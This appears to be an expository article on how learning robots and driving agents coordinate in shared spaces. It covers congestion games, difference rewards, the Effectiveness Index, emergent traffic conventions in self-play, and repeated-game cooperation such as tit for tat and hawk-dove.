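In a simple congestion game, ten robots travel from a store to a workshop every morning. The wide route always takes ten minutes. The narrow route takes as many minutes as there are robots on it, so one robot alone takes one minute and ten robots take ten minutes each.

The narrow route is never slower than the wide one, so robots that minimize only their own travel time may all take it. The ten robots then spend 100 robot-minutes in total, as much as if the narrow route didn't exist. The only other stable outcome has nine robots on the narrow route and one on the wide route, for a total of 91 robot-minutes. The tenth robot gains nothing by switching, because either route would take it 10 minutes.

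If *n* robots take the narrow route, the group's total is *n*² + 10(10 − *n*) minutes. The total is lowest, at 25 + 50 = 75 minutes, when five robots take each route. No robot then travels longer than it did when all ten were on the narrow route, and five arrive in half the time. But selfish robots won't keep to this split, because a robot on the wide route could cut its own trip from 10 minutes to 6 by switching to the narrow one. That would add a minute to the trip of each of the five robots already there.

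### Learning from the group's total

If each robot tried to minimize the group's total, none would have a reason to leave the five-and-five split. But robots that learn by trial and error would find it hard to discover this split from the total alone. Suppose that while the robots are still experimenting, between five and nine of a robot's companions take the narrow route each morning. The group's total is then between 75 and 91 minutes if the robot takes the wide route, and between 76 and 100 if it takes the narrow one. Whatever the others do that morning, the wide route gives the group a lower total, but a total of 84 can follow from either choice. The robot may need many mornings to learn which route is better, and it would need more in a larger group.

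Experiments with foraging robots suggest that this drawback is real. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch trained simulated teams of up to eight robots to sort red and blue objects into two bins. Some robots earned a local reward only for their own deliveries, while others earned a global reward whenever any robot on the team delivered an object. A third set learned from a version of Matarić's step-by-step rewards, which a robot also received for picking up an object or carrying it towards a bin.

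All the teams learned the task, but those with the global reward collected the fewest objects. The other two kinds of team did about equally well and matched the best program Balch had written by hand. Teams with step-by-step rewards settled on a policy soonest.

This doesn't show that local rewards are enough to teach yielding. Balch had built avoidance of other robots into every behaviour, so his robots didn't have to decide who should go first. Their rewards left out few of the effects they could control. In the route game, however, a robot's choice directly delays others, and a local reward doesn't count that delay.

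### The difference reward

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a reward that counts this delay without most of the noise. Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, notes that they first called it the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never lived. It is now usually known as the difference reward:

*D*ᵢ = *G* − *G*₋ᵢ.

*G* is the group's result, and *G*₋ᵢ is what the result would have been without agent *i*.

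In the route game, the group's result is its total travel time, and lower is better. Removing a robot from the wide route reduces the total by 10 minutes. Removing one from a narrow route with *n* users reduces it by *n*² − (*n* − 1)², or 2*n* − 1 minutes. That is the robot's own *n* minutes plus one minute for each of the *n* − 1 robots it was slowing down.

| Robots on the narrow route | One robot's own time there | Delay it causes the others | Its total cost to the group | Group's total |
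|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 91 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 75 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 76 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 91 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 100 |

A robot whose penalty is the total time it adds to the group's travel, including its own, prefers the narrow route if at most four others are on it, since its penalty there is at most 9 minutes, compared with 10 on the wide route. A sixth robot on the narrow route would have a penalty of 11 minutes, so it takes the wide route. Five robots on each route is now the only stable outcome.

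The difference reward is also easier to learn from. When five to nine companions take the narrow route, the robot's penalty for joining them is between 11 and 19 minutes, while its penalty for taking the wide route is always 10, so the robot can learn which is better from one morning on each route.

This works because a robot can't influence what would have happened without it, so any change in its behaviour changes its reward by exactly as much as it changes the group's result. Game theorists use the term *potential game* for a game with a single quantity that tracks every agent's gain or loss from changing its own action. With difference rewards, that quantity is the group's travel time. The selfish route game is also a potential game, but its quantity is 1 + 2 + … + *n*, plus 10 for each robot on the wide route. This is 65 for the best split and only 55 with nine or ten robots on the narrow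 route, so selfish robots drift towards the crowded outcomes.

With difference rewards, the best outcome for the group is always stable, but other outcomes may be stable too. In the corridor example, one of the two robots has a nearly flat battery and loses five times as much from each second of delay. If this urgent robot has learned to yield and the other to go, the pair loses 20 per meeting. The loss would rise to 120 if only the urgent robot changed its behaviour, because both would go, and to 36 if only the other robot changed, because both would yield. Either robot would therefore reduce its own difference reward by changing alone, although swapping roles would cut the pair's loss to 4.

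A bigger practical problem is working out what would have happened without the robot. In the route game, a robot can calculate this from just the number of others on its route and how much each one slows the rest. A designer who trains robots in simulation can rerun the same morning with one robot removed, but doing this for ten robots takes ten extra runs per morning. Foraging robots at work can't repeat a collision. *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (2024) suggests that communication could help robots simulate what would happen without a particular robot, but adds that this doesn't solve the credit assignment problem.

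### Adapting to crowding without a reward

Robots can also adjust how they step aside without estimating their effect on others. In *Adaptive Robot Coordination using Interference Metrics* (Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus), each simulated robot kept a running estimate of how crowded its surroundings were. The estimate rose when a collision was likely and fell otherwise, and it determined how long the robot backed away from a neighbour.

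Among the five fixed lengths tested, retreats of 50 simulation steps worked best for groups of up to 10 robots, and retreats of 500 steps worked best for groups of more than 20. The best fixed length overall was 200 steps, averaging 23.0 pucks collected across groups of 1 to 30 robots. The adaptive robots averaged 24.5. In another version, the estimate determined how long a robot waited before deciding it was stuck. Those robots averaged 19.2 pucks, compared with 17.6 for the best fixed wait. Their results were statistically indistinguishable from those achieved by knowing each group's size in advance and choosing the best of the five fixed waits for it.

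The method works without messages, and the robots can adapt within a single trial. But they don't learn whether a longer retreat helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues built in the assumption that a more crowded robot should back away for longer, and chose by hand how quickly the estimate should rise and fall.

### The Effectiveness Index

A robot that can choose among several ways of handling a collision needs some way to compare them. Erusalimchik (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Robot Coordination Based on Resource Spending Velocity*, a master's thesis supervised by Gal Kaminka at Bar-Ilan University, had robots do this with a measure called the Effectiveness Index:

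*EI* = (avoidance time + other costs) / (avoidance time + working time).

Avoidance time is how long the robot spends dealing with a collision, and working time is how long it then works before the next one. Other costs can include fuel. A lower *EI* is better, so the robot's reward is −*EI*.

Suppose a robot dodges a neighbour in 4 seconds but meets another after 36 seconds of work. Ignoring fuel, its index is 4/40, or 0.10. If it instead backs away for 10 seconds and then works undisturbed for 190, the index is 10/200, or 0.05. The longer manoeuvre is better because it takes up a smaller share of the robot's time, but a robot that only tried to keep each manoeuvre short would choose the dodge.

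The robot can't calculate the index until the next collision begins. It then uses a simple form of Q-learning to update the value of the method it used last time. The robot usually chooses the method with the highest value, but sometimes tries one at random. It needs only a clock and, if fuel matters, a fuel gauge. It doesn't need to know what task it is doing or exchange messages with other robots.

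Erusalimchik tested this in simulated foraging with groups of 3 to 39 robots. To handle collisions, the robots could steer away with some random noise, choose at random between pressing on and backing off, or back away. With unlimited fuel and 20 minutes, the learning robots did about as well as robots that always backed away. They also matched a later method by Rosenfeld and coworkers that uses thresholds learned before the trial to switch between ways of handling collisions.

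When fuel was limited, groups of learning robots had an advantage. They were the only groups in which every robot consistently had fuel left at the end. The method with thresholds learned in advance did worse than random choice if its training had ignored fuel use. The learning robots also did better in almost all group sizes when one of the methods used more fuel than reported. But because they had to learn while they worked, they lost much of their advantage when the trials lasted only 10 minutes.

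In one test, three real Sony AIBO robot dogs had up to ten minutes to bring four weighted cans to a corner of an arena 2 metres square. Dogs that always backed away in collisions collected the most cans per minute, followed by the learning dogs and then by dogs that steered away with noise. All three learning dogs had correctly rated backing away as the better method, but they still tried methods at random in up to 19% of collisions. They had trained for about 15 minutes beforehand, and a person had to signal some collisions because the dogs couldn't detect them reliably.

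The basic version keeps one value for each method, whatever the robot's situation. This can help when conditions change, because new experience soon replaces old. But in simulated mazes with narrow corridors, robots that learned separate values for different situations reached clearly more goals. Learning separate values takes more trials, because each situation needs its own.

### Does selfish learning serve the group?

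Each robot using the Effectiveness Index tries to reduce only its own losses. Erusalimchik treated collisions as a game to try to explain why this might also help the group. The analysis assumes that a given combination of methods always leads to the same avoidance time and working time, and that more working time means more pucks. If time is the only resource counted, a robot's payoff is then proportional to the share of its time it spends working, 1 − *EI*.

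A robot that minimizes its index therefore maximizes its own payoff. This maximizes the group's payoff too only if the robots settle on an equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. Erusalimchik cites work in economics showing that large populations of simple learners that meet at random can reach an equilibrium. But the results that favour an efficient equilibrium generally assume some public knowledge, which the robots lack, so the thesis leaves open whether the robots will reach one.

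The example of ten robots and two routes shows that even the best equilibrium might not be good enough. The better of the two selfish outcomes takes 91 minutes, while the best split takes 75 but isn't an equilibrium for selfish robots.

In a very similar experiment of Erusalimchik's own, four simulated robots used the index to choose between a short path and a slightly longer one. Over 21 runs, three of them settled on the short path while the fourth kept switching. When all four took the short path, they often got in each other's way, but the longer path added to the fourth robot's travel time, so its index was about the same for both. Erusalimchik treats this as a success because the two paths were almost equally good for that robot. But on the short path it probably also slowed the other three down, and if so, the group would have done better had it always taken the long one. A difference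 reward would have included the delay to the other robots.

### Counting other robots' time

Later experiments confirmed that the problem was serious. Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, report that robots using the original index often learned to save their own time at the expense of others, and that the whole group then did worse. Bar-Ilan University's *Evolution of the Rational Swarm Model* dates the search for a better-aligned index to 2016–2020. The two 2025 papers describe the result, which combines reinforcement learning with an estimate of the difference reward.

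Kaminka starts from the assumption that a group achieves more when its robots spend more time working. A second of work is worth *β*, and a second of avoidance costs *α*. To calculate a robot's difference reward, we have to decide what would have happened without it. At one extreme, the other robots would have had no collision and could have worked the whole time. At the other, they depended on this robot to resolve the collision and would have stayed stuck without it. Kaminka uses the former assumption, which worked well in experiments, and gives the absent robot a contribution of zero. The reward is then

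*D*ᵢ = *βP*ᵢ − *αC*ᵢ − (*α* + *β*) × (the other robots' total avoidance time),

where *P*ᵢ is the robot's own working time and *C*ᵢ is its own avoidance time. The other robots' avoidance time has a weight of *α* + *β* because each second of it has a cost and also replaces a second of work.

Suppose robot A wants to enter the home area as robot B is leaving. For simplicity, let *β* be 1 and *α* be 0, and suppose the next collision comes 40 seconds after this one, whatever A does. If A pushes forward, it gets past in 3 seconds, but B is stuck for 15 seconds. If A backs off, it loses 6 seconds and B loses 2.

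| | A's working time | Both robots' working time | A's difference reward | A's estimate of that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A pushes forward** | 37 | 62 | 22 | 34 |
| **A backs off** | 34 | 72 | 32 | 28 |

A selfish robot pushes forward because that gives it 37 seconds of work, compared with 34 if it backs off. The difference reward makes backing off better by 10, the same amount the pair gains when the robot backs off.

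A can't measure how long B is stuck, so it has to estimate, and the last column shows how the estimate can go wrong. Kaminka has each robot assume that its neighbours lose as much time as it does on average, so the robot multiplies its own average loss by the number of neighbours it can sense. If A uses its usual time for each manoeuvre, it subtracts 3 seconds for pushing forward and 6 for backing off, so pushing forward looks better again. Using one average for both manoeuvres wouldn't help, because A would subtract the same amount from each.

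If a robot estimates its neighbours' lost time from its own avoidance time for the manoeuvre, its estimated reward per second is *β* − *n*(*α* + *β*)*C*ᵢ/(*P*ᵢ + *C*ᵢ), where *n* is the number of robots involved, including itself. The fraction is the Effectiveness Index without fuel costs. If *n* is constant, the new reward ranks the manoeuvres exactly as the old one did. If *n* varies, the only difference is that crowded collisions get more weight. If the robot instead uses a single average for all manoeuvres, each collision carries the same penalty for the neighbours' lost time, which favours manoeuvres that delay the next collision. Either change may help a group, but the robot still cannot detect when its neighbour lost more time than it did.

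Kaminka reports that versions with an estimate of the effect on others did better than earlier ones, and that over 15 years the approach consistently beat hand-tuned collision-avoidance methods, except in the AIBO test. The experiments covered real and simulated robots, including a simulated warehouse. Rewards based on time worked at least as well as rewards based on the number of items collected, probably because time gives a robot more detailed feedback than occasional deliveries.

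But time can be a misleading measure. In some experiments, the robots learned to avoid collisions and so appeared to be working, but they achieved almost nothing because the program they followed between collisions was ineffective. Like Matarić's robots, they also have to tell other robots from walls, which can be difficult in practice.

There is also no proof that robots using this reward will find the best outcome for the group. According to Bar-Ilan University, an algorithm from Yinon Douchan's thesis converges to a local maximum, where no robot can improve the result by changing its own behaviour. The corridor robots that have learned the wrong roles are also at a local maximum.

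In most of the experiments, physically identical robots learned different ways of handling collisions, and Kaminka and Douchan conclude that groups generally do best when their members specialize like this. Balch, by contrast, found that the most diverse teams collected the fewest objects. But his robots were learning how to sort objects, which they could all do in the same way, while robots that meet in a corridor do better with different roles. His robots also started with random policies, so some of their diversity may have been left over from incomplete learning.

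### Signals from neighbours

Robots can broadcast how well they are doing so that their neighbours don't have to guess. Matarić's robots broadcast their rewards, but those were tied to particular events. In *How Situated Agents can Learn to Cooperate by Monitoring their Neighbors' Satisfaction* (Chapelle, Simonin and Ferber, 2002), simulated robots continuously broadcast a number showing how well their work was going. This "satisfaction" rose while a robot made progress, fell slowly when it lost ground, and fell quickly when it was stuck.

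Even without learning, the robots could respond to such signals. A robot that was in the way moved off if it received a negative signal stronger than its own satisfaction. A positive signal attracted help. But moving was not always the right response. Some robots pushed large plates to a base while others cut the plates into smaller pieces. A robot that tried to push a plate during cutting stopped the cutter's work, when it would have helped more by holding the plate still.

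Chapelle and coworkers therefore let the robots try different actions and learn from how their neighbours' satisfaction changed. The reward depended mainly on that change when it was large, and otherwise mainly on the neighbours' average satisfaction. If neighbours sent conflicting signals, the least satisfied one had priority.

Cutters learned to hold a plate steady while another cutter worked on it. They also learned to help push heavy plates, which nobody had programmed them to do. In one situation, the value of pushing rose from 0 to 0.12 in 35 attempts, enough to make it the preferred action. Robots also became less likely to move away from a dissatisfied pusher, because moving away didn't help the pusher.

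Unlike the Effectiveness Index, this reward includes the neighbours' progress but not the robot's own, so a robot could learn to keep helping others when its own work would be more useful. It also depends on robots reporting their satisfaction honestly and on the same scale. Chapelle and colleagues describe new behaviours in a small simulated environment designed to make the robots interact often, but don't report how much faster the group finished its work.

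A designer can avoid the need for such signals by rewarding considerate behaviour directly. *Emerging Social Awareness*, by Sequeira, Melo and colleagues, describes two simulated agents that shared an environment with little food. In one scenario, the agent that had just eaten restarted closer to the only food source, so it could keep eating while the other starved. Each agent earned 1 point for being full and lost 0.15 for being hungry. The agent that had eaten last could also earn points for leaving food alone and lose points for eating again.

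Sequeira and coworkers searched for the weights on these rewards that gave the two agents the highest combined score. They report that adding the rewards made the pair more successful. Neither agent had to estimate what the other lost by going hungry, because the designers had already decided that taking turns was the right rule and put it into the reward.

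## Rules that appear when many agents train in a crowded space

Agents that train together sometimes settle on a rule that nobody rewarded, such as keeping right. Each agent only tries to make progress and avoid collisions, and following the rule helps it do both once enough of the others follow it. A designer who instead rewards considerate behaviour has to know beforehand which behaviour is considerate.

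### How a convention gets started

Suppose ten robots keep meeting head-on in a corridor wide enough for two. Each robot can swerve to its own right or left. If both swerve right, or both swerve left, they pass each other. If one swerves right and the other left, they end up on the same side and lose 10 seconds each.

Neither side is inherently better. If a share *p* of the robots that a robot meets swerve right, its average delay is 10(1 − *p*) seconds if it swerves right and 10*p* seconds if it swerves left. When *p* is 0.55, these delays are 4.5 and 5.5 seconds. Some of the robots that swerved left will learn to swerve right, and if this raises *p* to 0.7, the delays become 3 and 7 seconds. The advantage of swerving right has grown from 1 second to 4, so the remaining robots learn it faster.

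An even split doesn't last either. If five robots swerve left and five swerve right, each robot meets four that swerve the way it does and five that don't, so it would do better to switch. Once one robot switches, the split is six to four, and the four in the minority have a reason to join the majority. If all ten switched at once, they would be no better off, but robots that learn from different meetings are unlikely to do this. Chance decides which side the robots settle on, so a second group might end up keeping left.

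*Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007), by Sen and Airiau, proposes a model of how learning agents might arrive at such rules. Each agent repeatedly plays the same game with different members of a population and learns from each encounter. Sen and Airiau mainly studied games with several equally good solutions, and asked whether the whole population would settle on the same one.

A robot that meets many others needs a rule based on something it can observe in any of them, such as which one is coming from the right. Two robots that only ever meet each other in a corridor with room for one could instead learn that robot A goes first, but that rule would be useless to a third robot.

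The rules that emerge also depend on who meets whom. *Emergence of conventions through social learning* (Airiau, 2015) considers agents in a fixed network that interact only with their neighbours. Suppose robots work in a long row and each meets only the robots next to it. If one half of the row keeps right and the other half keeps left, a robot at the border has one neighbour of each kind and gains nothing by switching. Two conventions can then coexist, although a single one would be better for everyone.

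The economist Peyton Young explains in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* that an established convention is self-enforcing because people prefer to follow it when they expect others to. But an agent used to a different rule can be at a disadvantage when it joins a group that follows the convention.

### Four-legged robots that learned to keep right

In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, four-legged robots learned to move to the right when they met head-on. The researchers trained them in a simulator with four copies of the environment, each containing 96 robots. In one scene, 16 robots changed places across an area of 8 by 12 metres. In another, 48 left an enclosure and walked along fenced paths. In a third, 32 walked in opposite directions among cylindrical obstacles. Each run lasted up to 20 seconds.

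Every robot used the same neural network, which chose a velocity 15 times a second. The network received the robot's own velocity, the direction of its goal and a depth image of only 16 by 12 pixels from a forward-facing camera. The robots couldn't exchange messages and didn't know each other's goals. A separate network controlled their legs.

The researchers calculated how a small change in velocity would affect a robot's penalties, instead of relying on trial and error. This is hard with a realistic simulator, because a robot's motion changes abruptly when its foot hits the ground. The researchers therefore used a realistic simulator to determine how the robots moved, and calculated how the network should change using a simpler model that treats each robot as a moving point. This method reached the final reward of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with only 2% as many samples.

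The network learned to minimize a weighted sum of eight penalties. A robot incurred penalties for departing from its target velocity, approaching an obstacle, coming close to hitting one, moving too fast, accelerating abruptly, moving in a direction it wasn't facing, facing away from its target direction, and moving slowly. The penalty for approaching an obstacle, for example, was

*v*(1 − *d*)²

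within a distance of one metre, where *d* is the distance in metres and *v* is the robot's speed towards the obstacle. No penalty concerned letting others pass or turning the same way as them.

The weights favour stepping aside over stopping where there is room. Suppose a robot's target speed is 1 metre per second. If it stops, it incurs a penalty of 1 for departing from its target velocity and about 0.9 for moving slowly. If it turns 30 degrees and keeps its speed, these penalties and the one for facing away from its target direction total only about 0.3. Turning 30 degrees the other way would incur the same penalties, so the formula doesn't favour the right.

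The robots nevertheless turned right consistently. When two groups met on a narrow bridge, all the robots moved to their right, including those at the back. The robots also learned to wait in open areas when others occupied the passages ahead, which kept them from blocking the way out.

The researchers hypothesize that yielding to the right may reduce collisions and help robots make progress in a crowd, which would make it stable once it had started. This could explain why the robots settled on one side, but not why they chose the right. The choice may have been chance. Since all the robots used the same network, even a slight tendency to turn right would have appeared in all of them at once, and further training could have strengthened it. If so, about half of repeated training runs should produce robots that keep left. The researchers used five random seeds to compare training methods,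 but they don't report which side the robots preferred in each. An asymmetry in the training scenes could also have favoured the right.

Training in a crowd wasn't enough to produce orderly behaviour. Robots trained with PPO under the same penalties and in the same environment often retreated abruptly when they met others. They also had trouble entering gaps narrower than 80 centimetres, while robots trained with the new method could get through some gaps of 50 centimetres.

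The new method also worked in groups larger than those used in training. The researchers placed 24 to 96 robots in a round enclosure, 11.8 metres across, with two exits. All the robots got out within 36 seconds, except for one in the group of 96. Robots between the two exits could get trapped, because others squeezed them from both sides and blocked their view of the exits.

In a maze, all 128 robots in the smallest group finished within 300 seconds. In groups of up to 512, fewer than 3% failed. Some of these fell after a collision when another robot suddenly retreated, and others caught their legs in the fence. The time for three quarters of the robots to finish rose in proportion to the size of the group, so about the same number got through per minute in groups of any size. In some overcrowded foraging groups, by contrast, the flow had collapsed.

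The researchers then used the network to control six real robots, without further training. Four robots took turns going through a gap wide enough for only one, and two teams of three changed places on a narrow bridge. The robots also crossed a row of trees, a pavilion with a stone table in the middle, and a cluttered room. The study gives no success rates for these trials, so they show that the behaviour can transfer to real robots but not how reliably. All six robots used the same network, so the trials don't show what happens when a robot that keeps right meets one that keeps left.

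### Robots that learned when to stay out

In a tunnel barely wide enough for two robots, keeping right helps little, and the group may do better if some members stay outside. Aina, Avinery and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Toward Task Capable Active Matter* with three robots that dug magnetic pellets from the end of a tunnel one and a half robot lengths wide and carried them home.

The idea came from fire ants. In earlier work, members of the same team found that ants in narrow tunnels often turn back when they meet oncoming traffic, and that some ants do much more of the digging than others. Ants usually dig tunnels about two ants wide, so two can pass easily, but a meeting of three or more takes longer to clear, and the robots had the same problem.

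Each robot had two probabilities that changed as it worked. One was the probability of turning back after bumping into another robot on the way to the pellets:

*P*(turn back) = 0.6√(*L*₀/*L*).

Here *L*₀ is the tunnel's original length and *L* is the robot's estimate of its present length, based on how far its wheels have turned. The probability is 60% at first, 30% when the tunnel is four times as long, and 19% when it is ten times as long. Turning back wastes more time in a long tunnel, and simulations had shown that robots should turn back less often as the tunnel grows.

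The other was the probability of entering the tunnel at all, which started at 100%. It rose when the robot brought pellets home and fell when it returned without any. The size of each change was

*η*(1 − *L*₀/*L*)²,

where *η* is a constant. A success or failure therefore changed the probability more than three times as much in a tunnel ten times its original length as in one twice its original length. A robot that decided not to enter rested for a minute, and its probability of entering rose slightly, so it wouldn't rest forever.

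Aina and colleagues compared these robots with two other groups, in three trials of three hours each. In one group, the robots always entered and never turned back until they had pellets. In the other, they always entered but turned back after 80% of collisions with other robots. The tunnel grew by one robot length for every 300 grams of pellets delivered.

The robots that adapted delivered the most pellets in every trial, and their lead grew as the tunnel became longer. Aina and colleagues plot this gain but don't give a number for it. The adaptive robots spent about 5% of their time in contact with each other, compared with more than 15% in the other two groups. Turning back at a fixed rate increased output but did little to reduce contact.

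The robots also came to divide the work less equally. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone does the same amount. For the number of trips into the tunnel, it was about 0.3, compared with 0.06 for robots that turned back at a fixed rate. With three robots, a coefficient of 0.3 could mean that one made 55% of the trips, another 35% and the third 10%. For fire ants, it was about 0.6. Aina and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of ants, since a tunnel has room for only a few at a time.

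The simple model of crowding shows why unequal work can increase total output. Suppose each companion in the tunnel reduces a robot's output by 30% of what it would produce alone. One robot then produces 1 unit an hour, two produce 1.4 and three produce 1.2, so two is best. If each of the three enters at random two thirds of the time, there are two in the tunnel on average, but sometimes there are three and sometimes only one or none. Their average output is 1.2 units an hour, the same as if all three dug constantly. If all three enter with the same probability, the most they can average is 1.25, at a probability of five sixths. If the same robot always rests and the other two always dig, the group produces 1.4.

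The robots could also produce 1.4 units by taking turns to rest, which would share the work fairly. But they would have to agree on whose turn it was, and Aina's robots couldn't communicate. Lasting differences between the robots regulated the traffic instead.

These differences could grow from luck, as a preference for one side of a corridor does. A robot that fails a few times rests more often. The others then meet less traffic, succeed more often and become more likely to enter. So when the first robot tries again, it is likely to find the tunnel busy.

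No robot received a reward for another's success. A robot that gets stuck in a tunnel often fails to bring back pellets, so it can learn something about the congestion from its own failures. Learning this way would work less well in the open, where one robot can delay another without losing much time itself.

The robots learned which of them should rest, but the researchers had already worked out that resting would help. They chose the formulas after simulations and preliminary trials showed that unequal work was useful in long tunnels but not in short ones. The experiment also changed how often robots turned back and how often they entered at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. With only three robots, it can't show whether the method would prevent jams in larger groups, where Aina and colleagues expect jams to be more frequent.

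### Learning to drive in shared traffic

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a much larger simulator developed at Apple to train driving agents. The agents learn by self-play, interacting with copies of themselves. Up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians shared each simulated world, and a single neural network controlled them all. By the end of training, the agents had covered 1.6 billion kilometres.

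Each agent earned rewards for reaching its destination and for staying centred in its lane and aligned with it. It received penalties for collisions, abrupt movements, and running red lights or stop signs. The weights on these rewards and penalties varied between agents, so some drove cautiously while others were likely to run red lights. Each agent knew its own weights but didn't know the other agents' weights or intentions.

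The rewards and the map contained some of the rules of the road. The agents earned rewards for following the lanes, for example, so they didn't have to invent the rule of keeping to one side. The training maps also included mirror images, so the agents practised driving on both sides of the road. No reward specified how to share a bottleneck, but the agents learned to take turns where two lanes joined, as human drivers do in a zipper merge, and to resolve occasional gridlocks.

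Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested how the agents behaved when an accident reduced several lanes of a highway to one. Early in training, the agents left their lanes and crashed. They then learned to avoid collisions, but only cars on the right got through. After about 3 million kilometres of training, cars in the leftmost lane sometimes merged, and after 90 million, every car got through reliably.

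Apple reports that the trained agents drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in its simulator, with less random disturbance than in training and every driver set to prioritize safety. For comparison, the researchers cite an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But human drivers face bad weather, mechanical faults and other people's mistakes, so the figures don't show that the agents are safer.

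A later attempt to reproduce the approach shows that agents can agree on who goes first without learning the human rule. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 32 agents in each 200-by-200-metre area. They then staged 63 conflicts in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line would have collided if neither had changed speed.

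There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the line from the cars, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 cases, so the cars must have relied on something else, perhaps their positions and speeds. This worked because both cars used the same network, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

### Partners that follow another rule

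A convention that works well within a group can be worse than none when groups mix. In the wide corridor, a robot that keeps left among nine that keep right loses 10 seconds in every meeting, while each of the others loses only 1.1 on average. If two groups of five with opposite rules share the corridor, every robot loses 10 seconds in five out of nine meetings, an average of about 5.6 seconds per meeting. If they all chose a side at random, they would lose an average of only 5. Robots that continued to learn could settle on a common rule, but robots that no longer learn, like the six quadrupeds, would keep colliding.

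Self-play can also teach an agent to rely too much on others to cooperate. Suppose a car saves 4 seconds by pulling out in front of another, and a crash is as bad as losing 200 seconds. Pulling out is worthwhile if the other car brakes more than 98% of the time. If the cars it trains with brake 99.5% of the time, it will learn to pull out. Among drivers who brake only 90% of the time, it would lose an average of 16 seconds per attempt.

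*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested for this problem by putting cars trained by self-play in traffic with other self-trained cars and with cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for simulated traffic. Their rate of at-fault collisions differed between the two kinds of traffic, and training for up to 100 billion steps didn't close the gap.

Sisask and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested their cars among scripted vehicles. A car would sometimes enter the oncoming lane to pass another vehicle and meet one coming the other way. Both braked in time, but then neither moved. Cars became stuck in 17% of the scenarios, and this was one of two reasons. In another test, 11% of the failures they examined occurred when their car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

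The cars were also tested with pedestrians who never gave way. When a pedestrian walked across a crosswalk on a fixed path, the car stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front in the remaining 15%. When a pedestrian was only waiting to cross, the car stopped in 39% of cases. The cars had trained with pedestrians who followed fixed paths, and they were not rewarded for letting anyone cross. They learned to avoid hitting pedestrians, but they did not learn to stop as a courtesy to someone waiting.

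In the Tartu simulations, the penalty for a collision varied between cars. Cars with penalties in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in about half of all collisions between vehicles, although fewer than a fifth of pairs included such a car. If one car in a pair had a low penalty, the size of the other's penalty made little difference to whether they collided.

Apple's results with unfamiliar traffic were much better. In one benchmark based on recorded human driving, Gigaflow's cars had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the car's fault. Most of the rest occurred because a simulated vehicle made the collision unavoidable or because the scenario began with a collision. In a staged left turn, the car turned if the oncoming vehicle yielded and otherwise waited.

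Sisask's cars had a higher collision rate in the same benchmark, but their networks were about a tenth of the size and had far less training. Gigaflow's advantage may come partly from scale. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* attributes its ability to cope with different traffic to the varied rewards, which expose each agent to many driving styles during training. But Sisask's cars also had varied rewards, so variety alone doesn't guarantee success.

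Gigaflow's variety also has limits. *SHRED* (2026) points out that all Gigaflow agents, including those representing cyclists and pedestrians, move according to the same basic model and receive their destinations in the same way. The scenarios based on recorded driving last only 8 to 14 seconds, and the surrounding cars follow a formula, so these scenarios don't test how a person would respond to an unexpected manoeuvre. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation.

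*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on a new city's map to adapt cars to its roads. The map can't show whether drivers there usually let others merge, so cars that practise only with each other may settle on a different custom.

One remedy is to keep the learned behaviour close to that of people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that agents that only maximize their rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans, so it adds a reward for behaving like a model trained on human driving. This should help agents learn conventions that people already follow, but it can also limit them. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that a related method keeps agents from exploring beyond the behaviour in its recordings.

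Another remedy is to reward the missing rule directly. Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. Giving way at a junction is harder to reward, because they haven't found a general way for a computer to determine whether a car has yielded. A car that slows down may be letting another go first or slowing for a bend.

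## Rules among agents whose goals conflict

Drivers who share a road usually all gain from following the same rule. But when two agents want the same thing and only one can have it, either may do better by breaking a rule that the other keeps. Matarić called such agents deserters and cited Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) on their effects. Axelrod studied players who meet repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did last time. In tit for tat, a strategy that Anatol Rapoport submitted to Axelrod's computer tournaments, a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move.

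Agents with conflicting goals can still have reason to keep to a rule if they interact repeatedly. In the earlier example, two robots want the same puck in different corners. The puck earns 10 points a day for the robot that has it, but if both fight over it, each gets 2. Suppose they agree that each will have it for half of every day, earning 5 points each. A robot that breaks the agreement gets 10 points that day, a gain of 5. But if the other robot fights on every later day, the first earns 2 a day instead of 5. If they have at least two more days together, it loses more than it gained.

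This threat works only if the robots might meet again. If both know which day is their last together, neither has a reason to keep the agreement on that day. Since they will fight on the last day whatever they do the day before, the threat gives them no reason to keep the agreement the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. If they don't know when they will part, the agreement can last, provided there is always at least a 62.5% chance that they will meet again the next day.

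The robot that lost out also has to meet the deserter again and recognise it. In a large group, a deserter could take a different robot's share each day and never face the same victim twice. Other members of the group would then have to punish it.

### The hawk-dove game

In the hawk-dove version of the puck contest, each robot loses 8 points in a fight instead of 3. If both give in, they share the puck. A robot's average payoff is:

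| | The other robot fights | The other robot gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **It fights** | −3 | 10 |
| **It gives in** | 0 | 5 |

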